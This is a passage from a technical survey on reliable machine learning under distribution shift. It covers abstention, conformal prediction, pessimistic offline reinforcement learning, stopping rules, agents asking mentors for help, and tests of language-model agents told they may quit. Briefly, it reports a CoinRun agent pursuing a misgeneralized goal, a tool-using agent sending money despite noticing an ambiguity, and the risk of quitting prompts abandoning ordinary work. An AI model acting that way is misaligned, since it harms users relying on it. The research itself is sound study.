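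A certified threshold does not prevent this, because it limits the error rate over the whole population. *SHIFT-JEV* cites work by Salem, Böhm and colleagues (2026) that also sets risk limits for groups, to stop errors in one group from exceeding a limit that holds overall. PQ learning has a similar gap in its limit on abstention. A system could abstain on every member of a group that makes up 1% of the training distribution and still meet a 1% limit.

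Jones and colleagues partly remedied this by training models with group DRO, which reduces the error of the worst-performing group instead of the average error. The resulting models had similar accuracy across groups before any abstention, and raising the threshold then improved accuracy for every group. Group DRO requires the developer to know each training example's group, which is not always possible. When the training data under-represent a group, Goldwasser and colleagues recommend collecting a more diverse sample even if it costs more, or in some cases not using machine learning at all.

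## Prediction sets and worst-case estimates

When its answer is uncertain, a system can return a set of labels that probably contains the right one, such as "cyst or tumour", or a range of values, instead of abstaining. It can also find the least favourable value that still fits the data and act on that.

### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, turns any model's predictions into sets with a chosen probability of containing the truth. For example, if a model predicts how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, a clinic could use conformal prediction to produce ranges that contain the true figure 80% of the time.

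1. The clinic runs the model on nine patients whose results it knows and who were not in the training data. These patients form the calibration set.
2. It sorts the sizes of the nine errors: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 14.
3. It picks the error with rank $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, where $n$ is the number of calibration patients and $\alpha$ is the permitted miss rate. Here the rank is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth smallest error is 9.
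4. For each new patient, it reports the prediction plus or minus 9. A prediction of 12 becomes a range of 3 to 21.

If the new patient comes from the same source as the other nine, the new error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case the range contains the true value. This holds even if the model is bad, but a bad model produces wide ranges. With a 95% target, the rule would require the tenth smallest of nine errors, which does not exist, so the range would have to be unbounded.

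The same steps work when the model predicts labels. The error can be one minus the model's probability for the true label, and the set then contains every label for which one minus the model's probability is at most the threshold.

The ranking argument relies on exchangeable data, so a shift can break it. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues built 90% ranges for the noise made by aircraft wing sections. The ranges contained the true value 90.2% of the time on ordinary test data and 82.2% after the researchers shifted the inputs. A shift can also make ranges needlessly wide. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), outcomes were easier to predict for the new inputs than for the old ones. Ranges of ±2.51 contained the true value 94.6% of the time, but ±2.13 would have met the 90% target.

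### Weights and unbounded ranges

Tibshirani and colleagues' remedy applies importance weighting to the calibration errors, with weights $w(x) = p^*(x)/p_0(x)$. For a new input $x$, the shares of the total weight are

$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_j w(x_j) + w(x)}, \qquad p_{\text{new}} = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_j w(x_j) + w(x)}.$$

The new input's error is unknown, so the method assigns its share of the weight to an infinite error. The threshold is the smallest error for which the shares of all errors up to that size total at least $1-\alpha$. When all weights are equal, this is the ordinary rule. Under covariate shift, with the correct weights and enough overlap, the prediction set again contains the truth with average probability at least $1-\alpha$.

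Suppose a clinic has 99 calibration patients and a 90% coverage target. Patients over age 90 make up 2% of a new hospital's patients, but the calibration set happens to include none. The 90th smallest calibration error is 9 mmHg, the 93rd is 11, the 97th is 15 and the largest is 24. The range for a patient over age 90 depends on how common such patients were in the old population.

| Over-90s in the old population | Weight of a new patient over 90 | Share of weight at infinity | Range |
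|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 1.0% | ±9 |
| 0.5% | 4 | 3.9% | ±11 |
| 0.25% | 8 | 7.6% | ±15 |
| 0.2% | 10 | 9.3% | ±24 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 17.1% | unbounded |
| none | infinite | 100% | unbounded |

Once more than 10% of the weight is at infinity, the known errors have less than 90% of the weight, so no finite range is wide enough. If the old population had no such patients, the theorem does not apply, and an unbounded range is the only safe output.

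The range widens because there is little evidence about patients over 90, even if the model works well on them. The finite ranges also don't guarantee coverage for this group. These patients are only 2% of the new population, so average coverage could stay near 90% even if every one of their ranges were wrong.

### When the weights are estimates

In practice, the clinic has to estimate the weights. It can train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and use $\hat{p}/(1-\hat{p})$ as the weight, where $\hat{p}$ is the classifier's probability that an input is new. In the wing-section data, weights estimated this way raised the share of correct ranges from 82.2% to 91.0%, about the same as with the true weights (90.8%). But those data had only five features. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that such ratios are very hard to estimate with many features, and that the guarantee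 no longer holds when the estimates are wrong.

A few very large weights can also make the threshold unstable. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, therefore learn weights capped at a limit $B$ and raise the target to make up for the weight they lose, which is

$$\Delta_B = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\left[\max(w(x) - B,\ 0)\right].$$

If a subgroup grows from 0.05% of the old data to about 1% of the new, its weight is about 21. Capping the weight at 10 loses 0.0005 × 11, or about 0.55 percentage points, so a 90% target becomes roughly 90.6%.

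Even with correct weights, the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a clinic might have drawn, so it may not hold for the one the clinic has. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, notes that without shift, ordinary conformal sets fall short of their target coverage for about half of all large calibration sets. He derives a correction that meets the target for a chosen fraction of calibration sets, such as 95%. In the subgroup example, the effective size of the calibration set is 21 times smaller than its actual size under earlier worst-case bounds, but only about five times smaller under his main term. With weights of up to 4, a 5% miss rate and 95% confidence, one of his simpler bounds still needs at least 1,100 calibration examples to rule out any possible answer.

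Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, bound what happens when the weights are wrong and the labelling rule may also have changed. With high probability,

$$\text{miss rate} \leq \alpha + \Delta_w \Delta_s + \Delta_{\text{shift}} + \eta_n.$$

Here $\Delta_w$ is the error in the weights, $\Delta_s$ measures how much the chance of a miss varies between inputs, $\Delta_{\text{shift}}$ measures the change in the labelling rule (which unlabelled data cannot reveal), and $\eta_n$ is sampling error. Errors in the weights have little effect if misses are about equally likely for all inputs. In their experiments, a method that ignored the shift failed to meet its target more often as the calibration set grew, because more old data gave it a more precise estimate of the wrong threshold.

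### Performance on real shifts

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, tested prediction sets under the severe shift caused by the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on records from the following months and tested them on records from after July. The sets were meant to contain the right label 90% of the time. They contained it 99.9% of the time on one task, between 72.7% and 87.0% on four tasks, and between 12.4% and 21.8% on three. Standard tests for a change in the inputs flagged all eight tasks, so they did not distinguish harmless shifts from those that made the sets badly unreliable. On the worst tasks the sets became smaller as they became less accurate, so a user who took a small set as a sign of confidence would have been misled.

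The best warning sign was how heavily a model relied on its most important feature. Across 16 tasks, this reliance had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the size of the drop. The relationship was much weaker for neural networks and random forests than for gradient-boosted trees, the type of model Lee mainly studied.

Lee also tried adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold as true labels arrive. On a task with 459 possible labels, it raised the probability that the prediction set contained the right one by 71.8 percentage points. But the sets then held 74% to 89% of all the labels (340 or more), so they gave the user almost no information.

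Other methods try to work without new labels. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) calibrate on the model's own guesses for the new inputs in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*. This reduced the loss of coverage on image datasets but made the prediction sets larger. For language models, *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration questions that are closer in meaning to the new question. When the subject changed on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, its sets contained the right answer more reliably than ordinary conformal sets.

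*Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) fixes the size of the prediction set and estimates how often the set will miss the correct answer, which suits a user who can only consider, say, three options. The thresholded-confidence method of Garg and colleagues estimated this miss rate more accurately on artificially corrupted photographs, but that method has no general guarantee under covariate shift.

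### Why no guarantee covers every input

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose predicted ranges are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. Patients care about their own case, so ideally each patient's range would have a 95% chance of being right, given everything the doctor knows about that patient.

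Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee this and remain useful. If the features vary continuously, some region around any new patient is so small that the old data almost certainly contain nobody from it. Patients in that region could respond to the drug in any way, and the old data would look the same. A method whose guarantee holds in every such case must therefore allow for every response. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem from 2012 and 2014 showing that the expected length of the range is infinite at almost every input, except at exact values that occur with positive probability. For a yes-or-no label and a 90% target, by the same argument, each label must be in the set at least 90% of the time, so the set contains both at least 80% of the time.

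Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee: 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to get this is to use ranges that miss only 0.5% of the time overall. Even if every miss falls in one such group, that group's miss rate is at most 0.005/0.1, or 5%. They proved that no method can do substantially better, so the guarantee requires ranges about as wide as 99.5% ranges.

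The guarantee is hard to meet because it must hold for every group, and a group could be any collection of patients. With enough data, useful ranges are possible for a simple list of groups, such as age bands. For groups defined by a linear rule on the features, useful ranges are impossible under a slightly stronger form of the guarantee when there are more than about twice as many features as examples, as is the case for most images if each pixel is a feature.

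### Guarantees for chosen groups and shifts

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, let the user choose what to protect. They start from the fact that a set $C(x)$ has exactly the right miss rate at every input if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\left(\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\} - (1-\alpha)\right)\right] = 0$$

for every function $f$. Their method asks for this only for functions in a chosen class. If $f$ is 1 for every input, the result is the ordinary average guarantee. If $f$ is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, it is a guarantee for that group. Any other non-negative $f$ describes a covariate shift in which inputs become more or less common in proportion to $f(x)$.

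The method fits a threshold $g(x)$ that can vary with the input, instead of a single threshold. For a list of groups, $g(x)$ is a sum of adjustments, one for each group that $x$ belongs to. For a 90% target, the fit minimises a loss that penalises errors above the threshold nine times as heavily as errors below it, which places the threshold at the 90th percentile. The method refits the threshold for each candidate answer, with the new input and that answer added to the data. The prediction set contains the answers whose error is at or below the fitted threshold.

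The result holds for any finite list of groups, even overlapping ones, and for all the chosen shifts at once. But small groups may get very wide sets. With $k$ groups and $n$ calibration examples, the probability that a set contains the truth can exceed the target by up to $k/((n+1)\Pr(G))$ in group $G$. For five groups and 1,000 examples, that is 5 percentage points in a group that makes up 10% of the population, but 50 in one that makes up 1%. At 50 points, the bound no longer rules out sets that contain everything.

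Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on predictions of violent crime rates in US communities. Ordinary conformal ranges met the 90% target on average but not when the researchers gave more weight to communities with a larger share of particular racial groups. The method's ranges met the target under all the weightings. The method could also estimate where its ranges would miss the target, and it identified communities with older populations.

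A user who does not know which groups matter can try to learn them. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use a small labelled sample from the new population to train an "audit" model that predicts the original model's errors. One version of their method then guarantees the coverage target separately for inputs with high and low predicted reliability. They tested it on lymph-node patches, 90% from the training hospital and 10% from another. Ordinary conformal sets met the 90% target overall but fell well short on the patches where the model was unreliable. The audited sets did better on those patches and had a similar average size. The gain depends on how good the audit model is, and it is hard to train with very few labels.

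These results mean that, without assumptions about the labels, a model can be called reliable on a population or a specified group, but not on a single input. Version-space agreement gives certainty at single inputs, but only by assuming that the labels come from a given hypothesis class.

Users also cannot identify a reliable region by looking for prediction sets with one label. Suppose a method for a yes-or-no task is designed to include the correct label in 90% of its sets, and it returns both labels for half the inputs. Those two-label sets always include the correct label, so the single-label sets can be wrong 20% of the time and the method still meets its target. Someone acting on single labels needs a limit on the error rate among the answers given, which a certified abstention threshold provides.

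### Worst cases over the rules that fit

A worst-case estimate is the range of predictions that the rules in the version space $V$ make for an input. Like version-space agreement, it depends on a well-specified class and correct training labels, but unlike weighted conformal prediction, it does not need overlap. In the one-number example, weighted conformal prediction must return both labels at 1.5, whereas the worst-case range contains only "positive" if the class is thresholds and both labels if it is intervals.

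Other methods take the worst case over distributions. Wang and Goel cite two from 2024 that protect against every shift within a given distance of the training distribution. The user has to choose the distance, and a larger one gives wider prediction sets.

For a single decision, the cautious choice is the action $a$ whose worst loss is smallest:

$$\min_a \max_{h \in V} \mathrm{loss}(a, h(x)).$$

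Suppose a patient needs a fall in blood pressure of at least 8 mmHg. The best estimate is 15 for drug A and 12 for drug B, so a doctor who uses only the estimates picks A. But nobody of this patient's age took A in the trials, and the rules that fit the data predict anything from 3 to 21 for A, compared with 9 to 15 for B. A cautious doctor picks B, which lowers blood pressure enough under every rule. If the best estimates are right, the patient's blood pressure falls 3 mmHg less than it would have with A, but still enough.

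If the range for B were 2 to 16 instead, neither drug would be certain to work, and A would have both the better estimate and the better worst case. The doctor would pick A either way, and the ranges would add only vagueness. With a hypothesis class so rich that each drug might do anything, the worst cases would be equal and the rule would give no reason to prefer either. Caution therefore changes a decision when the data constrain one option much more tightly than another. (Pessimistic planning applies the same idea to sequences of actions.)

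The rule also ignores how likely each case is. If only a few contrived rules predict a fall of 3 for drug A, avoiding A may be a mistake, especially if B has serious side effects.

Prediction sets raise the same issue. If a scan's set is "cyst or scar" and neither needs treatment, the doctor can send the patient home without knowing which it is. If the model's best guess is "cyst" but the set is "cyst or tumour", the doctor may have reason to order a biopsy that the best guess alone would not have prompted. A set that contains every possible diagnosis gives the doctor no more information than an abstention would.

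## Acting cautiously over a sequence of decisions

The doctor choosing between two drugs made one decision. When an agent makes many decisions in a row, each action affects the state it faces next, such as its position on a road or a patient's condition after a dose. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state. Changing the policy changes which states the agent reaches, so an agent can cause a distribution shift even if the world around it stays the same.

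Errors can therefore compound. A program that has learned to drive by copying a person might err on 1% of steps in familiar states. Over 100 steps, it makes one error on average if it always recovers, but about 37 if its first error takes it into unfamiliar states where every later action is wrong. Some errors, such as a crash, also can't be undone by driving well afterwards.

### Heaven or Hell

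*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses a small example to show why trial and error alone gives no guarantee. An agent starts in a state with two actions. One leads to Heaven, where it earns a reward of 1 on every later step, and the other leads to Hell, where it earns 0 forever. The agent can't leave either state, and nothing at the start indicates which action is which.

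Suppose the agent has $T$ steps and takes the first action with probability $q$. Compared with the best policy, it loses on average $(1-q)(T-1)$ if that action leads to Heaven and $q(T-1)$ if it leads to Hell. One of these is at least $(T-1)/2$, so every method loses on average at least half the available reward in one of the two worlds. Learning from experience doesn't help, because the agent finds out where the action leads only after it can no longer change its choice.

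Most learning theory avoids this problem by assumption. Some results assume that the agent can always get back to any state, or that someone regularly returns it to the start. Others compare the agent only with the best policy from the state it has reached. By that standard, an agent in Hell is acting optimally, since all its remaining actions are equally bad. These assumptions suit video games, which can be restarted, better than surgery, where a mistake can be permanent. An agent that can't safely experiment has to get its information elsewhere, for example from records of what others have done.

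### Planning with a pessimistic model

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed log of states, actions, rewards and next states, and can't try actions itself. It could fit a model that predicts the next state and then search for the policy with the highest predicted reward. But the model is inaccurate where the log has few examples, so a search over many policies tends to pick one whose predicted reward is too high.

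Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, guard against this by dividing all pairs of a state $s$ and an action $a$ into known and unknown. A pair is known if the learner can guarantee that the model's predicted distribution of next states, $\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)$, is within a total variation distance $\alpha$ of the true one. The pessimistic model sends every unknown pair to an extra state called HALT, which has no exit and gives a reward of $-\kappa$ on every step:

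$$\hat{P}_p(s' \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} \mathbf{1}\{s' = \text{HALT}\} & \text{if } (s,a) \text{ is unknown or } s = \text{HALT} \\ \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The agent then plans in this model as if it were the real world. (Earlier exploration algorithms used a similar split to send agents towards unknown states instead.)

Suppose a delivery robot discounts future rewards by 10% per step. Its usual route earns 1 per step, for a discounted total of 10. The model predicts 2 per step, or 20 in total, on a shortcut that nobody has logged. If the shortcut is unknown and $\kappa$ is 2, HALT brings a total penalty of 18 from the next step on, so the robot keeps to its usual route. This protects it if the shortcut contains a staircase, but if the prediction was right, the robot earns only half of what it could have.

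Let $J(\pi)$ be the total discounted reward of a policy $\pi$ in the real environment and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ its total in the pessimistic model. Rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, $\kappa$ equals $R_{\max}$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $D_0$ is the error in the estimated distribution of starting states. For every policy,

$$\hat{J}(\pi) \leq J(\pi) + \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,D_0 + \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha.$$

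If the last two terms are small, the real result can't be much worse than the plan. The pessimistic model may still undervalue a good policy, by the same two terms plus

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T_U}\right],$$

where $T_U$ is the step at which the policy first reaches an unknown pair. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, totals lie between −100 and 100. If the best policy first reaches an unknown pair at step 500, this extra term is 1.3, but at step 10 it is 181, so the agent may miss that policy altogether. Kidambi and colleagues prove that in the worst case no offline method can reduce the loss from missing data by more than a logarithmic factor.

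The guarantee is informative only when the model is almost exact on every known pair. In the same example, when $\alpha$ is 1%, the term in $\alpha$ is 198, which is nearly the whole range of possible totals.

Computing $\alpha$ requires knowing the true dynamics, so the practical version of MOReL trains four neural networks to predict the next state and labels a state-action pair unknown if any two predictions differ by more than a threshold. The theorem does not apply to this version, because the four networks can agree and all be wrong.

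The experiments used simulated robots learning to walk or hop, with 20 logs of a million steps each. MOReL had the best average result on 12 logs, and the next best algorithm did so on 5. On one log for a four-legged robot, MOReL scored 3,663, against 2,839 for the best earlier method. It did slightly worse than the best earlier method on all five logs for a robot called HalfCheetah. Planning without pessimism often matched earlier methods, but its performance could collapse after a few hundred rounds of improvement, while MOReL's stayed stable. MOReL's results depended heavily on the quality of the log, and its score for the four-legged robot fell to 1,001 when the log came from random actions.

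Later methods vary the penalty. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts MOReL's sharp cutoff with MOPO, which subtracts a graded penalty from the reward. The method in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the episode at an unknown state-action pair with no further reward. This discourages the agent from visiting such pairs only if it can expect positive rewards elsewhere.

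### Stopping at the first disagreement

MOReL's experiments tested the agent in the same simulator that produced the logs. If the dynamics change, a state-action pair that was known in the old environment may lead to a different state in the new one. Goel, Pei and Wang address this case in *Learning When to Stop*, where an agent imitates an expert and may stop partway through a run.

The learner has $m$ runs from the training environment, which record both the expert's states and the expert's actions, and $n$ runs of the same expert from the test environment, which record only the states. For example, a car company might have full records from its own fleet in one city but only dashcam footage from another, which shows where good drivers went but not how they moved the controls.

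Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, extends Rejectron from single predictions to whole runs. For policies that always choose the same action in the same state, it works as follows:

1. Keep every policy in the class $\Pi$ that matches the expert's action in every state of every training run. These policies form the version space.
2. Pick one of them as the base policy, which will control the agent.
3. Use the state-only runs to choose a small set of other policies from the version space, called validators.
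4. Run the base policy, and stop at the first state where any validator would choose a different action.

Suppose every junction in the first city has both a stop sign and a painted line. A policy that stops at signs and one that stops at lines both fit the records. At a junction in the second city with a line but no sign, only the second policy would stop the car. Because the policies differ there, the car hands over control or pulls over.

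Using the whole version space as validators would make the agent stop far too often, so the algorithm looks for a small set that suffices. A validator set is late for a policy on a given run if that policy departs from the base policy before any validator does. This matters because any policy in the version space might be the expert's. Goel, Pei and Wang prove that random sets of about $1/\rho$ validators keep the average share of late runs below $\rho$ for every policy in the version space, however long the runs are. Suppose 20 validators and one other policy are drawn independently from the same distribution. By symmetry, the chance that the other policy departs from the base policy before all the validators is at most 1 in 21. A game-theoretic argument extends this from a randomly drawn policy to any policy in the version space.

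State-only runs are informative because the base policy produces the same run as the expert until it first chooses a different action. If it stops before that point, it has done no worse than the expert would have.

The algorithm has two guarantees. Completeness limits how often it stops in the training environment. Soundness limits its regret in the test environment, which is its cost before stopping minus the expert's cost under the same stopping rule. With $n$ runs of each kind and probability at least $1-\delta$, the stopping rate and the regret (as a share of the largest possible cost of a run) are both at most

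$$6\sqrt{\frac{6k\ln|\Pi|}{n}}, \qquad k = \lceil \log_2(5/\delta) \rceil.$$

For a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, a million runs of each kind lower this limit to 14%. No method can improve on the rate, apart from logarithmic factors. The length of a run matters only through the run's largest possible cost and the size of the policy class. Applying Rejectron separately at each step would instead multiply the data needed by the square of the length.

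These guarantees allow any change in the dynamics, but they require that the expert's policy belong to $\Pi$ and that the expert act the same way in the same state in both environments. A driver who brakes earlier on ice meets the second condition only if the state includes whether the road is icy. Another version allows an expert outside $\Pi$, or two different experts, but its guarantees weaken as the mismatch grows. A third version handles policies that choose actions at random. It adds up small differences between policies over a run and stops when the total exceeds a set limit.

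The state-only runs must also exist before deployment, which may not be the case. Under a large shift, the agent could stop in nearly every run, because nothing limits how often it stops. The regret also excludes whatever happens after the agent stops, so a car that halts in a fast lane incurs no penalty for it. Goel, Pei and Wang therefore also analyse a handoff, where the expert finishes the run and the regret includes what happens after the agent stops. This assumes that an expert can take over at any moment without penalty.

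They tested an approximate version with handoffs in five simulated environments, using only 30 labelled runs in each. The table shows how often the agent handed over in the training environment, and how far the combination closed the gap between the base policy and the expert in the test environment.

| Environment | Change at test time | Handoffs in training | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
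| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 2.4% | 99.8% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 6.2% | 98% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 2.4% | 89% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 3.5% | 61% |
| Two-legged walker | Motors at 40% of their torque | 1.6% | 51% |

The expert plays the rest of each run after a handoff, so these figures measure whether the agent stopped in time, not how well it performed alone. Choosing validators carefully made a clear difference only for the pendulum. With handoffs in training limited to 5%, carefully chosen validators left 0.2% of the gap in that environment, against 27% for validators picked at random. In the other four environments, random validators and a simple vote among the policies did about as well as carefully chosen validators.

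Training validators to disagree with the base policy on the test states mattered more. For the walker, this closed 51% of the gap, compared with 16% when the validators were just retrained copies. The method had no effect when the researchers shoved the walker only once, at the start, because the later states looked like the training data.

### Asking a mentor

Both methods so far fix the agent's knowledge before deployment. Plaut argues in his research agenda that this will never be enough for agents in open-ended settings, because developers can't cover every situation in training and some new situations are ambiguous no matter what the learner does. For example, a coffee-making robot that has only seen clear worktops has no evidence about whether it may break a vase standing in its way. Having a person check every action becomes impractical with many agents, and people may be too slow.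 Plaut proposes that agents detect unfamiliar situations themselves, ask a mentor for help, and act cautiously until it arrives.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when an agent can stay safe by asking a mentor for help. The agent's payoff on each step is its chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, and it aims to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. A high average payoff isn't enough, since an agent that is 99.9% safe on each of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of getting through them all. The agent never sees its payoffs and learns only by asking what the mentor would do.

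Asking the mentor occasionally is not enough in general. Suppose a million inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, while the other has a risk of catastrophe that peaks at 1 in 20,000 in the middle and falls to zero at the edges. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help predict which is safe in the next. An agent that asks 1,000 times learns about at most 1,000 sections and must guess in the others. It guesses wrong about 450,000 times at an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. The mentor would have been safe throughout. The paper proves that, in the worst case, any method is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if its number of requests grows more slowly than the number of steps.

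To rule out such cases, the mentor's policy must come from a class that a learner could learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent also needs a way to carry advice from one state to another, which the researchers call local generalisation. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the payoff for action $a$ in state $s$ and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then for some constant $L$ and all states $s$ and $s'$,

$$\left|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))\right| \leq L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert.$$

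In other words, following the mentor's advice for a similar state costs little. The agent uses this on every step:

1. It predicts the mentor's action from earlier answers.
2. It finds the nearest state on record in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that state is more than a distance $\varepsilon$ away, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor shows it and adds the answer to the record.
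4. Otherwise it takes the predicted action. It also asks at random now and then, to improve its predictions.

A wrong prediction then adds at most $L\varepsilon$ of risk, because the mentor chose the same action in a nearby state. Learnability keeps the number of wrong predictions low, so the total added risk relative to the mentor approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

The 2025 paper extends this result to agents that must also earn reward in environments with irreversible actions and no resets. Plaut and colleagues measure regret as the difference between what the mentor and the agent would each earn from the same starting point. An agent that enters Hell while its mentor enters Heaven is therefore charged for every step it spends there. Leaving out constants and logarithms, both the regret and the number of requests grow as

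$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Both grow more slowly than $T$, so over time the agent does almost as well as its mentor and asks less and less often.

That can take a very long time. For a million steps, the expression is 3% of $T$ when the number of dimensions, $n$, is 1, 53% when it is 10, and 93% when it is 100. With 10 dimensions, the expression falls to 10% of $T$ only after $10^{22}$ steps. Much of the delay comes from having to cover the whole space with questions, and the researchers expect that starting with existing data would help.

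The agent must also compute distances between states exactly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. As with the smoothness assumption, these distances must reflect what matters for the decision. The agent needs only the distance to the nearest recorded state, but no existing detector provides it reliably.

### When the coin moves

Experiments with the video game CoinRun show how far real detectors fall short. The player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin. The agent still avoided enemies and crossed gaps, but it often passed the coin and ran to the end. Training had rewarded "get the coin" and "go right" equally, much as the photographs in the tank story fitted both tanks and sunshine.

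Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let such an agent ask for help from a mentor, a second agent trained with the coin in random places. The mentor chose the action only on the steps where the first agent asked. Using any of five scores based on the agent's action probabilities to decide when to ask worked better than no help, but asking at random moments worked better still. With these scores, the agent mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. A one-class detector, which learns what training inputs look like and flags anything else, did only about as well as random asking when it used the agent's internal features.

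To find out why, they trained two programs on the moved-coin levels to decide when to ask. The program given the screen asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The program given only the agent's internal features asked more often when the coin wasn't visible (13.4%) than when it was (6.1%), mainly near ledges. The agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin, because it could earn its reward without doing so. If that's right, no score computed from those features could have revealed that the coin had moved.

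In a newer study that Plaut reports, a mentor who is asked for help keeps control for the rest of the level. The two best methods were to ask when the top action probability is low and to ask with a fixed probability on every step. Ensembles and one-class detectors did no better than asking at the start of randomly chosen levels. The fixed-probability method is the same random asking that did well in 2024, so the two studies agree more than they seem to. It works because running to the wall is harmless, and the longer the agent goes without finishing, the more likely it is to have asked for help. Plaut acknowledges that help would often come too late if reaching the wall killed the player.

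More varied training may be a simpler remedy here. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in testing. But the researchers knew which feature to vary, and developers of a general-purpose agent often won't.

### Telling language models they may quit

Language models can also act as agents by calling tools that send email or move money. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether such agents become safer when told they may quit. They used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools and the user's request leaves out something important. In one task, the user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

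Each of 12 models attempted every task under three prompts. The standard prompt did not mention quitting. The simple prompt allowed the agent to quit at any time. The specified prompt required it to quit if it could not rule out harm from any available action or lacked the information to act safely, unless it could safely learn more first. A colleague who knew nothing about ToolEmu wrote the specified prompt. Another language model then graded safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

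The specified prompt raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03, while the simple prompt raised safety by only 0.17. In the Bitcoin task, the agent with the simple prompt noticed the ambiguity and sent the money anyway. The table compares the standard and specified prompts for five of the models.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
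| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.77 | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

Plaut, who supervised the study, points out that it lacks a baseline prompt that asks for safety without mentioning quitting. This seems to matter, because Llama 3.3's average safety score rose by 0.12, and quitting 2% of tasks, as it did, can raise the average by at most 0.06. Quitting could explain GPT-5's gain only if nearly every task it quit went from the worst safety score to the best. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from greater care on tasks the models completed, or from chance.

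The small loss of helpfulness also depends on the choice of tasks. All 144 were risky and underspecified, and the models already scored poorly on most of them, so quitting could not reduce helpfulness much. The study did not measure how often the same prompt would make an agent abandon ordinary work. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

### Objections to acting cautiously

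One objection is that mentors are scarce and slow. Plaut replies that an agent takes less of a person's time if it asks for help only when it needs it than if someone watches it constantly, and that it can wait or use a fallback until an answer comes. He adds that in high-stakes work, nobody should deploy agents that people cannot at least partly supervise.

This is persuasive when requests are rare and independent. But a distribution shift may affect all the agents at once, and requests would then surge, as the scans sent to specialists did in the hospital example. The theorems also assume that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. Plaut expects that commercial pressure will put agents into use without enough supervision, so he also studies caution without a mentor, where an agent that abstains gets no feedback.

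Another objection is that doing nothing can be harmful. A patient with sepsis gets worse while a system waits, and an agent that quits halfway through moving a company's files may leave them in a worse state than before. Plaut answers that caution means following a fallback known to be safe, which need not be inaction. When every option is risky, the agent should leave the choice to a supervisor, who may decide to take the risk. This answers the objection in principle, but someone still has to find a fallback that remains safe in the unfamiliar conditions that trigger it. Pulling over is a good fallback for a car on most roads, but not in a tunnel with no hard shoulder. Some states may have no safe fallback, and then the agent has to compare the risks of acting and waiting.

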